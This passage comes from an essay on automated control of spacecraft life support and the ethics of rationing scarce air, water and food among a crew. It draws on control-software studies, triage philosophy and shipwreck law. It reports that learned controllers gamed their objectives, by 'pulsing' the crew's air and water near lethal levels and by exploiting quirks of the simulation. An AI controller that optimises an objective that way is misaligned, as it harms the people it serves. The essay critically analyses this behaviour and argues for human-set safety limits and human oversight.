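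Engineers could suspend a single procedure or a whole subsystem while 3T continued monitoring. They took control this way, for example, to stop the software from injecting carbon dioxide into the plant chamber while someone was inside. The injections were routine for growing the wheat but could have harmed anyone tending it.

In a later test, from spring 2001 to spring 2002, 3T controlled a water recycler with more than 200 sensors and actuators (devices such as pumps and valves) and was running 98.75% of the time. The downtime came to about four and a half days over the year, which a crew with a reserve tank could get through. No crew drank the water, and an engineer checked the system three or four times a day. Engineers also did most of the top-level control that the planner had handled in 1997.

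The hardware that builders buy also affects what software can detect. Bonasso and colleagues recall a meeting at which the project's manager chose pumps that gave no speed reading, because the alternatives either couldn't handle the pressure or cost too much. A single pressure sensor had to cover eight tubes, so the software would need three to five minutes to detect whether a pump had responded to a command. The engineers judged this delay harmless for a water recycler, but in an oxygen supply it would use up much of the time available in a fast leak.

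3T used only procedures that people had written in advance, so its builders could check them before the crew depended on them. *Interactive Simulation-Based Testing of Product Gas Transfer Integrated Monitoring and Control Software* (Malin, Fleming and Hatfield, 1998) describes tests of the sequencer against simulated pumps, tanks and chambers. But a control program of this kind fails in situations that nobody has coded for, and an emergency shortage is likely to be one. Because of this weakness, some of the same engineers tried software that learned its own strategies.

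### A simulated crew on short air

Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Subramanian, in *Distributed, Autonomous Control of Space Habitats* (2001), began with a deliberately simple simulation of four people, run in one-hour steps. The controller decided how much energy to give the air, water and food systems, how hard the crew worked, and when to draw on stores that held 25 hours' supply. The mission ended if the hourly air supply per person stayed below a quarter of normal for more than three hours, or if the water supply did for more than ten. A similar rule applied to food.

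A program that learns a strategy needs an objective function, the quantity it tries to maximize or minimize. The team tried two, the number of hours before the mission ended and the amount of "science" the crew produced. The simulation calculated science by adding up the air, water and food the crew received and multiplying by 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, depending on how hard they worked.

They also tried two methods of learning. Reinforcement learning tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually favours the actions that lead to more reward. The version here, Q-learning, keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it updates the estimate:

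$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, and $\alpha$ controls how quickly new experience replaces old. The team set $\alpha$ to 0.9. Under the first objective, the program earned one point for each hour survived. Under either objective, it lost 10,000 points when the mission ended.

The other method, a genetic algorithm, starts with random plans, tests each in the simulation, keeps the best, and alters and combines them to make new ones. At first, each plan was a single group of settings that the simulation repeated every hour. The team then allowed plans with settings that could change from hour to hour.

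| Controller | Objective | Hours until the mission ended | Science produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule: use the stores first | – | 56 | 324 |
| Q-learning | Hours | 38 | – |
| Q-learning | Science | 20 | 322 |
| Genetic algorithm, one group of settings | Hours | 31 | up to 148 |
| Genetic algorithm, one group of settings | Science | 26 | 184 |
| Genetic algorithm, many groups of settings | Hours | 702 | 1,243 |
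| Genetic algorithm, many groups of settings | Science | – | over 1,800 |

The first attempts did no better than an obvious rule. The 702-hour plan lasted about 29 days, more than twelve times as long as that rule, using a method its developers call pulsing. It let the crew's air and water fall to very low levels, released some water from the store, then some air, and let both fall again. The air store ran out at hour 671 and the water store at hour 675, and the mission ended about 30 hours later.

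The science figures confirm that the simulated crew received less than a normal supply of air and water. With a normal supply, four people would produce at least 2.4 units of science an hour, even at the lowest activity level. The crew averaged less than 1.8 over the 702 hours. The program was still following its objective, which counted an hour on barely enough air the same as an hour on plenty.

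The team then gave the reinforcement learner a narrower job, deciding each hour which stores to use. Its reward was also more elaborate. It was the square of the science output, multiplied by the levels of the air and water stores and by the amounts of air and water passing through the crew. The learner also pulsed and never settled on one strategy, and its results ranged from 264 to 910 units of science. Rewarding a controller for the crew's air and water protects them less than setting minimum levels for both. Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Subramanian argued that, with people in the system, a learning controller must stay within safety margins that engineers set.

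### BioSim and the length of the mission

The simple model's successor, BioSim, came much closer to a real life-support system. *Simulating Advanced Life Support Systems for Integrated Controls Research* (Kortenkamp and Bell, 2003) describes a program in which crew members differ in sex, age and weight, and their use of oxygen, food and water depends on what they are doing. Simulated equipment breaks, and sensors give slightly wrong readings. BioSim simulated about 200 hours per second on an ordinary computer of the time, so an 850-day Mars mission would have taken less than two minutes.

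It also let a controller deal with real shortages. In one of Kortenkamp and Bell's examples, the water recycler is permanently damaged and the controller gives less water to the crops so that the crew has enough. Few people would object to that decision, though more might if the crew needed those crops for food the next month.

Their demonstration used a genetic algorithm to choose a mission's starting conditions, including crew size and the amount of supplies. Over about 600 trials, it found configurations that lasted longer and longer, scoring them only on mission length. Four hundred litres of drinking water lasts four people 40 days and three people about 53, so a program that counts only days would rate a crew of three higher. If it counted person-days, the two crews would tie at 160. Crew size is an ordinary planning choice before launch, but once four people are aboard and short of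 water, the score based on days would rise if one of them died.

Kortenkamp and Bell proposed comparing controllers by a different measure, mission productivity, which depends on how long and how well the crew works on the mission's tasks. Shortages of oxygen, water, food or sleep lower it. A program using this measure would protect the crew's health only to the extent that it affected their work.

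The learned controllers did better in BioSim. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Control Life Support Systems*, Klein, Subramanian and colleagues (2004) trained one that found "unobvious strategies for maximizing mission length" and outperformed a controller designed by an expert. It did so by exploiting nonlinearities in the simulation, where output is not proportional to input. In the simpler 2001 model, for instance, the air recycler cleaned no air if it received less than one unit of energy. A strategy that exploits such a threshold works in practice only if the real machine has the same threshold. A longer mission is also not evidence of whether the simulated crew had enough to eat, drink and breathe.

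In *Reinforcement Learning in the Control of a Simulated Life Support System*, Quasny and Pyeatt (2004) trained a program to control only the water recycler. It learned to do this well enough that lack of water no longer ended the simulated mission. In a Texas Tech University thesis of the same title, the simulated mission lasted nearly 450 days before something other than lack of water ended it. This result is more reassuring than pulsing because recovering more water reduces the need to ration it.

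*Planner-Based Control of Advanced Life Support Systems* (Muscettola, Kortenkamp and colleagues, 2005) describes a simulated system that used a planner at every level of control, for quick reactions as well as long-term decisions. Biswas and colleagues modelled a 90-day stay by four astronauts in a lunar habitat, with a supervisory controller above separate controllers for the crew chamber, water, air and power. Life-support control was still a research topic in April 2025, when the French aerospace school ISAE-SUPAERO (2025) advertised a PhD position on life-support systems that use living organisms, with reinforcement learning and decision-making under uncertainty among its keywords.

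### Six thousand kilocalories for three people

In most of these experiments the software divided supplies between people and machines, between people and plants, or between today and next week. Dividing food among individuals is much easier to compute. Suppose that Ana needs 3,000 kilocalories a day, Boris 2,500 and Chloe 2,000. They need 7,500 in total and have 6,000. A program can find the best division almost instantly under any of these objectives:

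| Objective | Ana | Boris | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the smallest ration as large as possible | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Make the smallest fraction of need as large as possible | 2,400 | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Minimise the sum of the squared shortfalls | 2,500 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Feed Ana fully because she is doing the repairs, then make the smallest ration as large as possible | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

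Chloe gets all the calories she needs under the first objective and three quarters of them under the third and fourth. Boris gets 2,000 calories under three of the objectives, but if Ana's repair work comes first, he falls short by 1,000 a day and would lose about two pounds of body fat a week. Anderson is right that an AI could quickly work out a rationing schedule, but the schedule would depend on which objective someone had chosen.

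An engineer can also make this choice without noticing, by giving the program an objective that seems neutral, such as minimising the total shortfall. Every division in the table leaves the same total shortfall of 1,500 kilocalories, so the result would depend on some detail of the code, such as whose name came first. Squaring the shortfalls before adding them is a standard way to break such ties. It gives everyone the same shortfall of 500 kilocalories, which is a sixth of Ana's need and a quarter of Chloe's. The next section covers whether that is fair, but an engineer could settle the question just by squaring the shortfalls out of habit.

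People can also limit what a program may do to meet its objective. If everyone must receive at least 1,600 kilocalories, a program that puts Ana's repair work first gives her 2,800 and the others 1,600 each. The 2001 simulation had no such minimum apart from the conditions that ended the mission, and the genetic algorithm kept its crew close to those conditions.

The program's allocation also depends on how each person's need is estimated. Suppose 400 of Ana's 3,000 kilocalories go on exercise that she could skip for a week. If the program counts her need as 2,600 and gives everyone the same fraction of their need, she gets about 2,200 instead of 2,400, Boris gets about 2,110 and Chloe about 1,690. Under that objective, anyone who reports a higher need gets more food, so a crew that understood the program would have a reason to exaggerate.

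## How should a short supply be divided?

Philosophers and doctors have long argued about the principles behind the four ways of feeding Ana, Boris and Chloe. Doctors face the problem when patients outnumber ventilators or donated organs. *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) groups eight simple principles under four aims: treating people equally, favouring the worst off, maximising total benefits, and promoting and rewarding usefulness to others. The paper concludes that no single principle covers everything that matters, so a workable system has to combine several.

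Anyone aboard a spacecraft who could divide the oxygen also needs it, whereas a hospital doctor who allocates a ventilator usually doesn't need it.

### Equal shares

Equal shares are the easiest division to defend because anyone can check them and nobody has to judge anyone else's needs. But they leave people who need more with a larger shortfall, which is why Ana lost a third of her food under equal rations and Chloe lost nothing.

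According to the philosopher John Broome's theory, as Sharadin (2016) summarises it in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, a fair division satisfies people's claims in proportion to their strength. If each person's claim to food is as strong as their need, all three should get the same fraction of what they need, which was 80%. Minimising the squared shortfalls takes the same number of calories from each person, which would be unfair to Chloe on Broome's theory. In favour of that method, all three would lose about a pound of fat a week, but Chloe, who is probably the smallest, has the least to spare.

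*Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's view that an equal division among people with equal claims is perfectly fair, even if each of them gets very little or nothing. On this view, if a crew with equal claims didn't have enough oxygen to keep everyone alive, sharing it equally would be fair even if they all died. Anyone who thinks the crew should avoid that outcome needs a reason other than fairness.

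The Talmud, the main source of Jewish religious law, discusses two men in a desert with enough water for only one of them to reach safety. Freitas (1978), in *Survival Homicide in Space*, a law-school paper on whether astronauts may kill one another to stay alive, reports one sage's opinion that they should share the water and both die, so that neither watches the other die. Freitas calls this view widely accepted. But the Talmud then gives Rabbi Akiva's ruling that the man holding the flask should drink, because his own life comes first. Akiva's ruling wouldn't help a crew much, because no one aboard owns the oxygen.

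### Saving the most lives

Suppose you have a supply of a drug that six people will die without. One needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth each. Most people would save the five, but in *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) argued that you have no duty to.

A spacecraft crew could face a similar choice. By the Parkland formula, a standard first estimate of the fluid a burn patient needs, an 82 kg astronaut with burns over 30% of the body would need almost 10 litres in the first day, about as much as four healthy people would drink in that time.

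Taurek starts from the common view that you may give David the drug if he is your friend and the five are strangers. He reasons that if liking David is enough to release you from saving the five, you had no duty to save them in the first place, because a real duty would not disappear so easily. An army doctor who has to treat five soldiers, for example, may not give their drug to a foreign friend. Taurek then supposes that the drug belongs to David. If the five told David that their deaths would be worse than his, he could ask, "Worse for whom?" David wrongs nobody by keeping his own drug, and Taurek argues that if David may save himself with it, you may save him with yours.

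*Innumerate Ethics* (Parfit, 1978) replied that David may be free to save himself because the life is his own, and you may be free to save him because he is your friend. Neither permission shows that numbers don't matter when the person choosing has no such tie. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance. Parfit agreed that an equal chance is worth something, but not enough. If you could save one person's life or another person's arm, a coin toss would give the second person a chance to keep the arm, yet you should save the life. Parfit thought that five lives outweigh one in the same way. "Each counts for one," he wrote. "That is why more count for more." He therefore thought that saving the five still gives David equal weight.

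Parfit's position seems stronger for a crew's common stores. Taurek's permission depends on owning the drug or caring specially about one of the patients, but a commander or program controls the oxygen on behalf of the whole crew. David's question still matters, though, because saving more people is a good reason for the others to want the supply divided that way but gives David little reason to agree.

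Maximising the number of survivors would also tend to disadvantage the largest crew members. The largest man modelled in the first section uses nearly as much oxygen as two of the smallest women. If the crew were otherwise alike, a program that maximised survivors would always deny supplies to the largest person first, and that person would usually be a man.

Members of the public broadly favour getting the most benefit from a scarce supply. In *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, Keßler and Krumpal (2025) asked 1,998 people in North America and Europe to imagine advising on which of two patients should get the only ventilator. Participants also rated eight rules from 1 (not fair at all) to 6 (very fair).

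| Who has priority | Mean fairness rating |
|---|---|
| Whoever is most likely to survive | 5.0 |
| The youngest | 4.4 |
| The sickest | 4.2 |
| Whoever will have the best quality of life afterwards | 3.8 |
| Whoever is likely to help others in future, such as a parent | 3.7 |
| Whoever has helped others in the past | 3.3 |
| Whoever arrived first | 3.3 |
| Whoever wins a lottery | 2.4 |

When participants could leave a choice to chance, they did so for only 20.3% of the pairs, although 61.6% of participants did so at least once.

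These results may not apply to a crew. The participants were choosing for other people, and the imaginary patients differed sharply. For example, one might have a 20% chance of survival and the other 80%, or one might be 25 and the other 75. Astronauts are mostly healthy adults of working age, so unless one of them is injured, their chances of survival are about the same. Hulsbergen, Eijkholt and colleagues (2020) accept a lottery when patients' chances are about the same in *Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a guide for neurosurgeons. Persad and colleagues also include a lottery in the combined system they recommend, but they give priority to younger people who haven't yet lived a complete life. In a crew whose members differ in age by only ten or fifteen years, applying that priority strictly would put the oldest person last, and that person might well be the commander.

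### People whom the others depend on

Hulsbergen and colleagues tell doctors not to rank patients by their general usefulness to society, because those judgements are subjective and unfair to people with chronic illnesses or disabilities. They make an exception for healthcare workers, who can treat others once they recover. On a spacecraft, a similar exception would protect a pilot.

A crew could decide whether to give someone priority by asking whether fewer of the others would live if that person died. If only one person can land the ship, keeping that person alive helps save the rest, so the crew can give the pilot priority without claiming that a pilot's life is worth more. A doctor qualifies only if someone is likely to need one before help arrives. A scientist who might make a great discovery doesn't qualify under this test, and any priority for her would have to come from the goals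 of the mission.

The answers also depend on training and equipment. A second pilot or a reliable automatic landing system would remove the first pilot's special claim to the supply. Crew members who understood this would have a reason not to teach each other their jobs. Hulsbergen and colleagues warn that people can abuse the choice of which occupations get priority. On a spacecraft, the list would be so short that everyone could see who was left out.

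When everyone can survive on less, the same argument supports only a larger ration. Ana could have more food while she does the repairs, but the extra should stop when she finishes.

### Lots and volunteers

A lottery requires little information about the candidates and is hard to corrupt. For things that can't be divided, such as a seat, Broome recommends a weighted lottery, in which people with stronger claims get better chances. But someone has to set the weights, and a crew would probably struggle to show that an engineer's claim deserved odds 30% better than a scientist's rather than 10% better.

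People have used lotteries to decide who dies. Freitas recounts that after a whale sank the American ship *Essex* in the Pacific in 1820, four starving men in one of its boats drew lots to choose whom to kill and eat. Owen Coffin, the cabin boy and the captain's nephew, lost the draw. The captain offered to shoot anyone who touched him, but Coffin accepted the result, and the men drew lots again to decide who would shoot him.

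If Coffin had refused, the others would have faced questions that Freitas takes from the legal scholar P. Shuchman. Does the loser of a lottery still have a right to defend himself? If he kills his attacker, is that murder? May the others kill someone who refused to take part? One argument that they may is that a person who stays out of the draw still expects to share in what it saves. But a person can also object to the whole procedure. In 1884 Brooks, a seaman and one of four castaways from the yacht *Mignonette*, opposed drawing lots because he didn't want to kill anyone or be killed.

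Relying on volunteers seems to avoid these problems. In 1928 the American judge Benjamin Cardozo argued that no one has a right to save some people by killing another. He said people may choose to give up their own lives, but if too few do, everyone must face the danger together.

It can be hard to tell a volunteer from someone who has given in to pressure. Freitas got the idea for his paper from Martin Caidin's novel *Marooned*, in which three astronauts have enough oxygen for only two of them to last until rescue. Mission control hints by radio that they should reduce their needs. One of them, in tears, offers to go because he uses the most oxygen, and the other two say nothing. (The commander goes outside instead.)

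A volunteer can also be mistaken about whether the sacrifice is necessary. In another of the *Essex*'s boats, a 17-year-old begged the first mate to kill him. The mate refused because he thought choosing to die was a sacrilege, and a ship rescued them later that day.

Freitas also cites the space lawyer G. S. Robinson, who asked whether the victim had agreed to the possibility in a contract before the mission. Such a contract would settle who had accepted the lottery. But an astronaut who has to sign it to fly is under pressure too, and may feel differently if they are chosen.

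### Five days from Mars

Lin and Abney bring these principles together in one case in *Introduction to Astronaut Bioethics*. Four people are five days from landing on Mars when micrometeorites pierce the hull and cause a slow leak. Unless one of them stops breathing immediately, all four will suffocate before they land. If they wait even one day, at most two can survive.

Lin and Abney ask who should be sacrificed if a crew bound for Mars runs short of supplies. The captain could volunteer, but might be needed to land the ship. They ask whether the victim should be the scientist, or the doctor or engineer, whom the settlers will need on Mars. They also ask whether at least one man and one woman should survive so that the settlers can have children, or whether the crew should draw straws. They don't choose an answer, but they argue that people should decide in advance, because panic may impair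 their judgement.

The terms of the case determine the oxygen supply almost exactly. Let $S$ be the oxygen available for breathing, in person-days, after subtracting whatever will leak away. Four people need $4 \times 5 = 20$ person-days to reach Mars. If one dies at once, the other three need 15 and can survive, so $S \ge 15$. If all four breathe for a day, $S - 4$ is left with four days to go. Three people would then need 12, and Lin and Abney stipulate that three can't survive, so $S - 4 < 12$. Therefore

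$$15 \le S < 16$$

The crew has at least 75% but less than 80% of the oxygen it needs. If everyone used a quarter less, all four would live.

By the figures in the first section, they could probably come close to that without drugs and reach it with them. An astronaut who slept around the clock would use about 37% less oxygen than normal. Even with the smallest store, each person could spend about seven hours a day awake, without exercising, if they slept for the other seventeen. If the pilot kept to a normal day to prepare for landing, the other three could still make up the difference by sleeping for about 22 hours a day. Few people could sleep that long unaided, and lying awake uses somewhat more oxygen than sleeping, but drugs could address these problems without anyone having to die.

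Lin and Abney's dilemma therefore exists only if the crew cannot make such a cut, perhaps because the figures already assume complete rest. A program that assumed normal consumption for four people over five days would report a lethal shortage even if the crew could survive by rationing.

Suppose the figures do assume complete rest. Waiting then costs lives in steps. If all four people breathe for $t$ days, $k$ of them can reach Mars only if $k(5 - t) \le S - 4t$. This gives a deadline for each number of survivors:

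| Number who can reach Mars | Latest time to decide, in days |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 |
| 1 | 3.3 to 3.7 |

The ranges reflect the uncertainty about $S$. With 15 person-days of oxygen the crew must act at once, and with 15.9 it can wait almost 22 hours. A measurement error of about 6% in the store would cover that range. If the crew misses the first deadline, it loses nothing more by spending another day and a half looking for the leak.

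The estimate might also be wrong about whether anyone has to die. Let $p$ be the chance that a day of checking will show that all four can live. Acting now saves three people, while waiting saves four with probability $p$ and two otherwise, for an average of $2 + 2p$. Someone who counted only expected survivors would wait if $p$ was more than a half. Waiting would be right even at a much smaller $p$ for someone who thought it worse to kill a person than to fail to save one.

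Even a saving too small to keep all four alive would make waiting safer. If everyone could use 10% less, the crew could delay the decision for 40 hours and still save three, even with the smallest store. Checking the estimate during that time would not reduce the number of survivors, so waiting is worthwhile if there is any chance that the supply will last longer than estimated. On Apollo 13, three hours of new measurements moved the predicted end of the water supply by 44 hours.

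A crew should act early on an uncertain estimate if the action can be reversed. If a faulty gauge leads the crew to rest for a day, they lose a day's work. Killing someone because of the same gauge is irreversible, so the crew should wait as long as the calculated supply allows before considering it.

### Trapped groups have rarely killed

Freitas looked at what people have done when trapped with too little air, food or water, and found that they very rarely killed one another:

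- In 1953, 22 men survived in the stern of the sunken Turkish submarine *Dumlupinar* with air for a few hours. They read from the Koran and sent greetings to their families by telephone, and they died together.
- After a fire in 1909, 21 miners at Cherry, Illinois, sealed themselves off from the smoke and rationed water to two swallows a day. They tied up a man who stole some, but there was no talk of killing, and rescuers reached all of them after a week.
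- In 1947, 14 miners at Centralia, Illinois, used their last hours of air to write farewell letters. Freitas thinks it almost certain that a few could have survived until rescue if most of the others had died sooner.
- William Bligh and 18 others, cast adrift from the *Bounty*, sailed about 4,000 miles in an open boat with very little food, and nobody suggested killing anyone.

He also found exceptions, but in several of them the killers wanted a body to eat. He writes that people in snowbound groups never killed to make the stores last longer. The closest match to rationing is the raft of the French ship *Medusa* in 1816. Fifteen people who expected to survive debated whether to give the sick half rations of wine, which would have hastened their deaths, or none. The sick could have died more slowly under a rationing schedule, but the fifteen decided to throw them into the sea. This gained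 them nearly a week's supplies, and a ship found the survivors during that time.

Freitas gathered well-known disasters from books and magazines, so the collection is not a random sample, and survivors have good reason to keep quiet about a killing. Still, several of the groups that didn't kill left letters, spoke by telephone or survived to describe what had happened.

Freitas nevertheless predicted that such killings might become accepted, even commonplace, in space, because astronauts would be isolated, far from rescue, and able to calculate their remaining hours of life with a precision that shipwrecked sailors lacked. No crew has yet done this, and the Apollo 13 forecasts were much less certain than he expected. But if he is right that certainty makes killing more likely, software that shows how many hours the supply would last for four people and for three could lead a crew to consider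 killing one of its members when it would otherwise never have discussed it.

### Two courts disagreed about necessity

The American case is *United States v. Holmes* (1842). The ship *William Brown* hit an iceberg off Newfoundland in 1841, and 41 people crowded into a leaking longboat. The next night the boat began to fill, and the mate ordered the crew to lighten it. The crew's only rules were to spare the women and not to separate married couples. Sixteen passengers went overboard. A ship rescued the others the following morning. A jury convicted Holmes, one of the sailors, of manslaughter.

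Justice Baldwin had told the jury that the law can excuse a killing from necessity, but only on strict conditions:

- The danger must be instant and overwhelming, and people must already have tried all ordinary means of saving themselves.
- The killer must not have a duty to put the victim's safety first. Sailors have that duty to passengers, so any sailors the boat doesn't need must die before a passenger does. The captain and enough sailors to handle the boat must stay.
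- If people can foresee the danger and have time, they must consult each other and give those in equal positions an equal chance. Baldwin knew of no fairer method than drawing lots.
- The killer's own belief that the killing was necessary doesn't settle the matter, and neither does an order from a superior if the order was unlawful.

Baldwin sentenced Holmes to six months' hard labour and a $20 fine, and the authorities later remitted the penalty.

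The England and Wales High Court was stricter in *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884). On their twentieth day adrift from the *Mignonette*, Thomas Dudley and Edwin Stephens killed Richard Parker, a sick cabin boy of about 17. They and a third man, Brooks, fed on his body until a ship found them four days later. The jury found that the men would probably have died if they had not eaten Parker, and that he would probably have died before them.

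The court still held that it was murder, and that a person may not kill an innocent to save his own life. Lord Coleridge asked who could judge such a necessity, and whether anyone should compare lives by strength, intellect or something else. A necessity defence would leave that decision to the person who stood to gain from it. Dudley and Stephens could not have known that killing Parker would help, since a ship might have come the next day or not at all. Another judge, Grove, added that if no ship had come, the same reasoning would have justified a second killing and then a third. The court sentenced both men to death, and the Crown commuted the sentences to six months in prison.

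Grove's argument is weaker on the way to Mars. Dudley did not know when a ship would come, but Lin and Abney's crew know their landing date. One death is therefore enough unless their figures are wrong, in which case they may face the same choice again two days later.

Freitas thought the American rule was more humane and expected American courts to apply it in space. On his reading, astronauts who owe each other no special duty may draw lots. On a flight with paying passengers, the crew would first have to draw lots among themselves. He expected courts to combine this with the "choice of evils" rule in the Model Penal Code, a model statute for American states. That rule justifies an otherwise criminal act if it prevents a greater harm. A proposed federal version, which Congress never enacted, would have allowed sacrificing one person to save two or more others, but not to save only one.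 That version could cover Lin and Abney's crew but not the two men in the Talmud's desert.

This was a law student's forecast, and no court has tested it. Freitas notes that much of what Baldwin told the jury, including the part about lots, went beyond what the case required. The first condition would also be a serious obstacle, because a crew that killed someone without first trying to use a quarter less oxygen would not have exhausted the ordinary means of saving itself. The same lottery might be excusable on an American spacecraft but lead to a murder conviction on a British one, because a spacecraft's country of registration keeps legal control over the people aboard.

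### Would it matter if a machine decided?

Software doesn't need oxygen, so it has nothing to gain from a crew member's death. This answers part of Coleridge's objection, and history suggests that part is important. The sailors on the longboat threw out only passengers. Dudley and Stephens chose the weakest person aboard. Some starving members of the Donner Party, a group of settlers trapped in the mountains in the winter of 1846, wanted to kill their two Indian guides because they thought Indians were worth less than white people. One man eventually shot both guides. A program given only each person's oxygen use could not favour friends or single out an unpopular crew member. Its engineers could also test it on thousands of simulated crews before launch, and anyone could check that it treated similar cases the same way.

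But Coleridge also asked how anyone could measure one life against another, and whoever writes the software's objective function would still have to answer that question. A program that always sacrificed the heaviest person would be impartial in the sense that it applied the same rule to everyone, but the rule would be hard to defend. A crew can also choose impartially without software, by drawing straws. Everyone can watch that draw, whereas the loser of a draw inside the life-support computer would have to trust the code.

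Consent is harder to preserve when a machine acts. Owen Coffin had a chance to refuse after he lost the draw, and his uncle had offered to protect him. If software closed a valve as soon as it selected someone, that person would have no chance to refuse to die, and the others would have no chance to refuse to kill. Such refusals have saved lives. In the Donner Party, a man named Eddy blocked a plan to kill one of three women and warned them, and all three survived.

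A machine would also make it less clear who was responsible. Hulsbergen and colleagues write that no single algorithm, meaning any fixed procedure, can fully relieve doctors of the burden of triage, and that the treating physician remains responsible. Baldwin's rule about orders suggests something similar for a crew. An astronaut who closed a valve because a program recommended it would be in much the same position as Holmes, who had obeyed the mate. If the program closed the valve by itself, the survivors would have killed nobody, which might comfort them. Responsibility would then fall on the people who had approved the program, perhaps years earlier and without knowing who would be aboard.

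A program can therefore provide most of its benefit by advising the crew. Without naming anyone, it can calculate the deadlines, show how much everyone would save by resting, and point out when a gauge is too inaccurate to support a decision. If it also displays the name of the person whose death would save the most oxygen, it is still only advising, but it puts that person under the kind of pressure that the astronauts in *Marooned* felt. The crew could reasonably want the calculations and warnings but forbid the program from naming anyone.

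The Mars case allows time for advice, unless the store is at the very bottom of its range. A sudden leak may not allow time, and Baldwin would have excused a crew from drawing lots in that situation. A rule that closes the hatch on whichever compartment is leaking works a little like a lottery, because nobody knows in advance who will be inside. It stops working like one if the software checks who is inside before deciding whether to wait.

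## May the mission come before one crew member's health?

Anderson worries that software would put the mission above an individual's health. Whether that would be wrong depends on what "the mission" means, which could be the flight's scientific and political goals, the ship's safe return, or the survival of the rest of the crew.

### One litre, three possible uses

Suppose a crew of four has ten litres of water a day until they land. Three of them need two litres each to work normally. The fourth, Dan, has a kidney condition and needs three to avoid permanent damage. That leaves one litre, but something else on board needs two. Someone suggests cutting Dan to two litres to cover the shortfall. He would survive, but with permanent kidney damage.

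If the water is for a plant experiment, the case for cutting Dan's ration is weak. The experiment would mostly benefit people on Earth, and a later crew can grow the plants, but Dan's kidneys won't recover. Gerstenmaier chose science equipment over extra food in 2004, but much less was at stake.

If the water cools the computers that the crew needs for landing, the case for putting the mission first is much stronger, because Dan will die too if the landing fails. He would lose some kidney function but survive, so he has his own reason to agree. This argument works only if he needs the ship to get home. The station's crew in 2004 could have left in a Soyuz capsule, so staying protected an expensive laboratory rather than their lives. Harming Dan to save a ship that everyone could safely abandon would be harder to justify.

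If the water is for a crewmate with burns who will otherwise die, Dan may gain nothing from giving it up. The case for taking it then depends on the crewmate's death being much worse than damage to Dan's kidneys. Parfit's example of one person's life against another's arm supports taking the litre. If losing the litre would kill Dan, the argument fails because the harms are equal.

Even then, Dan's water should not be cut first. The other healthy crew members could each drink a little less. They could also give some of their own water to the experiment if they thought it was worth the thirst, but that wouldn't entitle them to give up his.

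### Six principles and Dan's ration

*Health Standards for Long Duration and Exploration Spaceflight* (2014), by the Institute of Medicine, then part of the US National Academies, is the main attempt to work out how much risk NASA may ask astronauts to bear. It recommends six ethics principles for decisions about health standards and missions. The right-hand column here extends them to rationing in flight.

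| Principle | What NASA should do | Applied to Dan's water |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | Exhaust all feasible ways to reduce the risk | Turn off other uses and ask the healthy crew to drink less first |
| Beneficence | Consider the mission's benefits and who receives them | Count the experiment, but note that Dan gets little from it |
| Favourable balance of risk and benefit | Make sure the benefits sufficiently outweigh the risks | Kidney damage might be acceptable to save a life, but hardly to save some plants |
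| Respect for autonomy | Let astronauts choose voluntarily and keep them informed throughout the mission | Tell Dan before changing his ration, and ask him |
| Fairness | Treat equals equally, share burdens fairly and use fair procedures | Give a reason that would apply to anyone in his position, and let him dispute it |
| Fidelity | Provide health care for life in return for astronauts' sacrifices | Treat his kidneys for as long as he lives |

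The balance of risk and benefit can change during a flight. The Institute of Medicine gives the examples of a technical failure that prevents a mission from meeting its objectives and an injury that makes continuing more dangerous for one astronaut. It recommends monitoring for such events and revising missions under way. A broken water recycler could both reduce what the crew gets done and put Dan in more danger. Software that still used the values its designers chose before launch would then give the science too much weight.

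Political goals are harder to classify. The Institute counts damage to NASA and to the future of space exploration among the harms that planners should consider. A failed mission could prevent later crews from flying. But this also gives the agency a stake in the answer. The National Academies' *Recommendations for Ethics Responsibilities and Decision Framework*, the same report's chapter on applying the principles, warns that an agency responsible for both flying missions and managing their risks may have a conflict of interest. It recommends independent advice before NASA approves any mission that would break a health standard.

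That chapter divides decisions into three levels: whether NASA should ever exceed its health standards, whether a particular mission justifies doing so, and who should fly on it. All three come before launch. The report offers little guidance on sharing harm among people already aboard, beyond the principle that the crew's risks should be as fair as possible, given that some jobs, such as spacewalking, are more dangerous.

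### A crew is not a single patient

Rajput, Mayor and colleagues (2023), in *Medical ethics of long-duration spaceflight*, tried to fill this gap with principles for medical decisions in flight. Their literature search found only one publication that fully met their criteria, the Institute's report. They recommend guidance focused on the crew "as a single entity" and say that mission priorities should be considered alongside each person's autonomy and wellbeing.

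There are good reasons to consider the whole crew when treating one member. One patient could use up all the antibiotics, leaving none for a later, more serious infection. A badly injured astronaut who refused an amputation could endanger everyone else. Rajput and colleagues therefore expect that crews may have to withdraw supply-intensive care much earlier than doctors on Earth would.

But treating a crew as one entity hides the difficulty in Dan's case. A surgeon may remove a patient's leg to save that patient's life, because the person who loses the leg is the one who survives. Cutting Dan's water for the sake of a burned crewmate would harm him to benefit her, so he could reasonably ask for a justification that the amputation doesn't require.

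Rajput and colleagues also accept that astronauts may sometimes have to withhold information from one another or break promises for the good of the crew or the mission. The Institute, by contrast, wants astronauts to be told about risks throughout the flight. A program that followed Rajput and colleagues' view might reduce Dan's ration without telling him, to keep the crew calm. He would then lose his chance to object or to warn that the program had his medical needs wrong.

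In the European guideline *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) during spaceflight*, Hinkelbein, Kerkhoff and colleagues (2020) point out that one death may jeopardise the whole mission, so the crew's interests may conflict with those of the dying person. They offer this as a question for reflection, not as a recommendation.

The mission's needs could lead a crew to stop treatment too late or too soon. The crew might keep trying to revive a pilot it needs after treatment has stopped helping him, or give up early to save medical supplies. The guideline would have the crew member with the most medical training decide when to stop, after consulting doctors on Earth if the radio delay allows. It recommends ending hopeless treatment, partly to save drugs and equipment for later emergencies. But it cites an estimate that fewer than 5% of astronauts would survive a sudden cardiac arrest in space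 and still recommends full treatment whenever possible, so poor odds alone are not a reason to save the supplies.

### What did Dan agree to?

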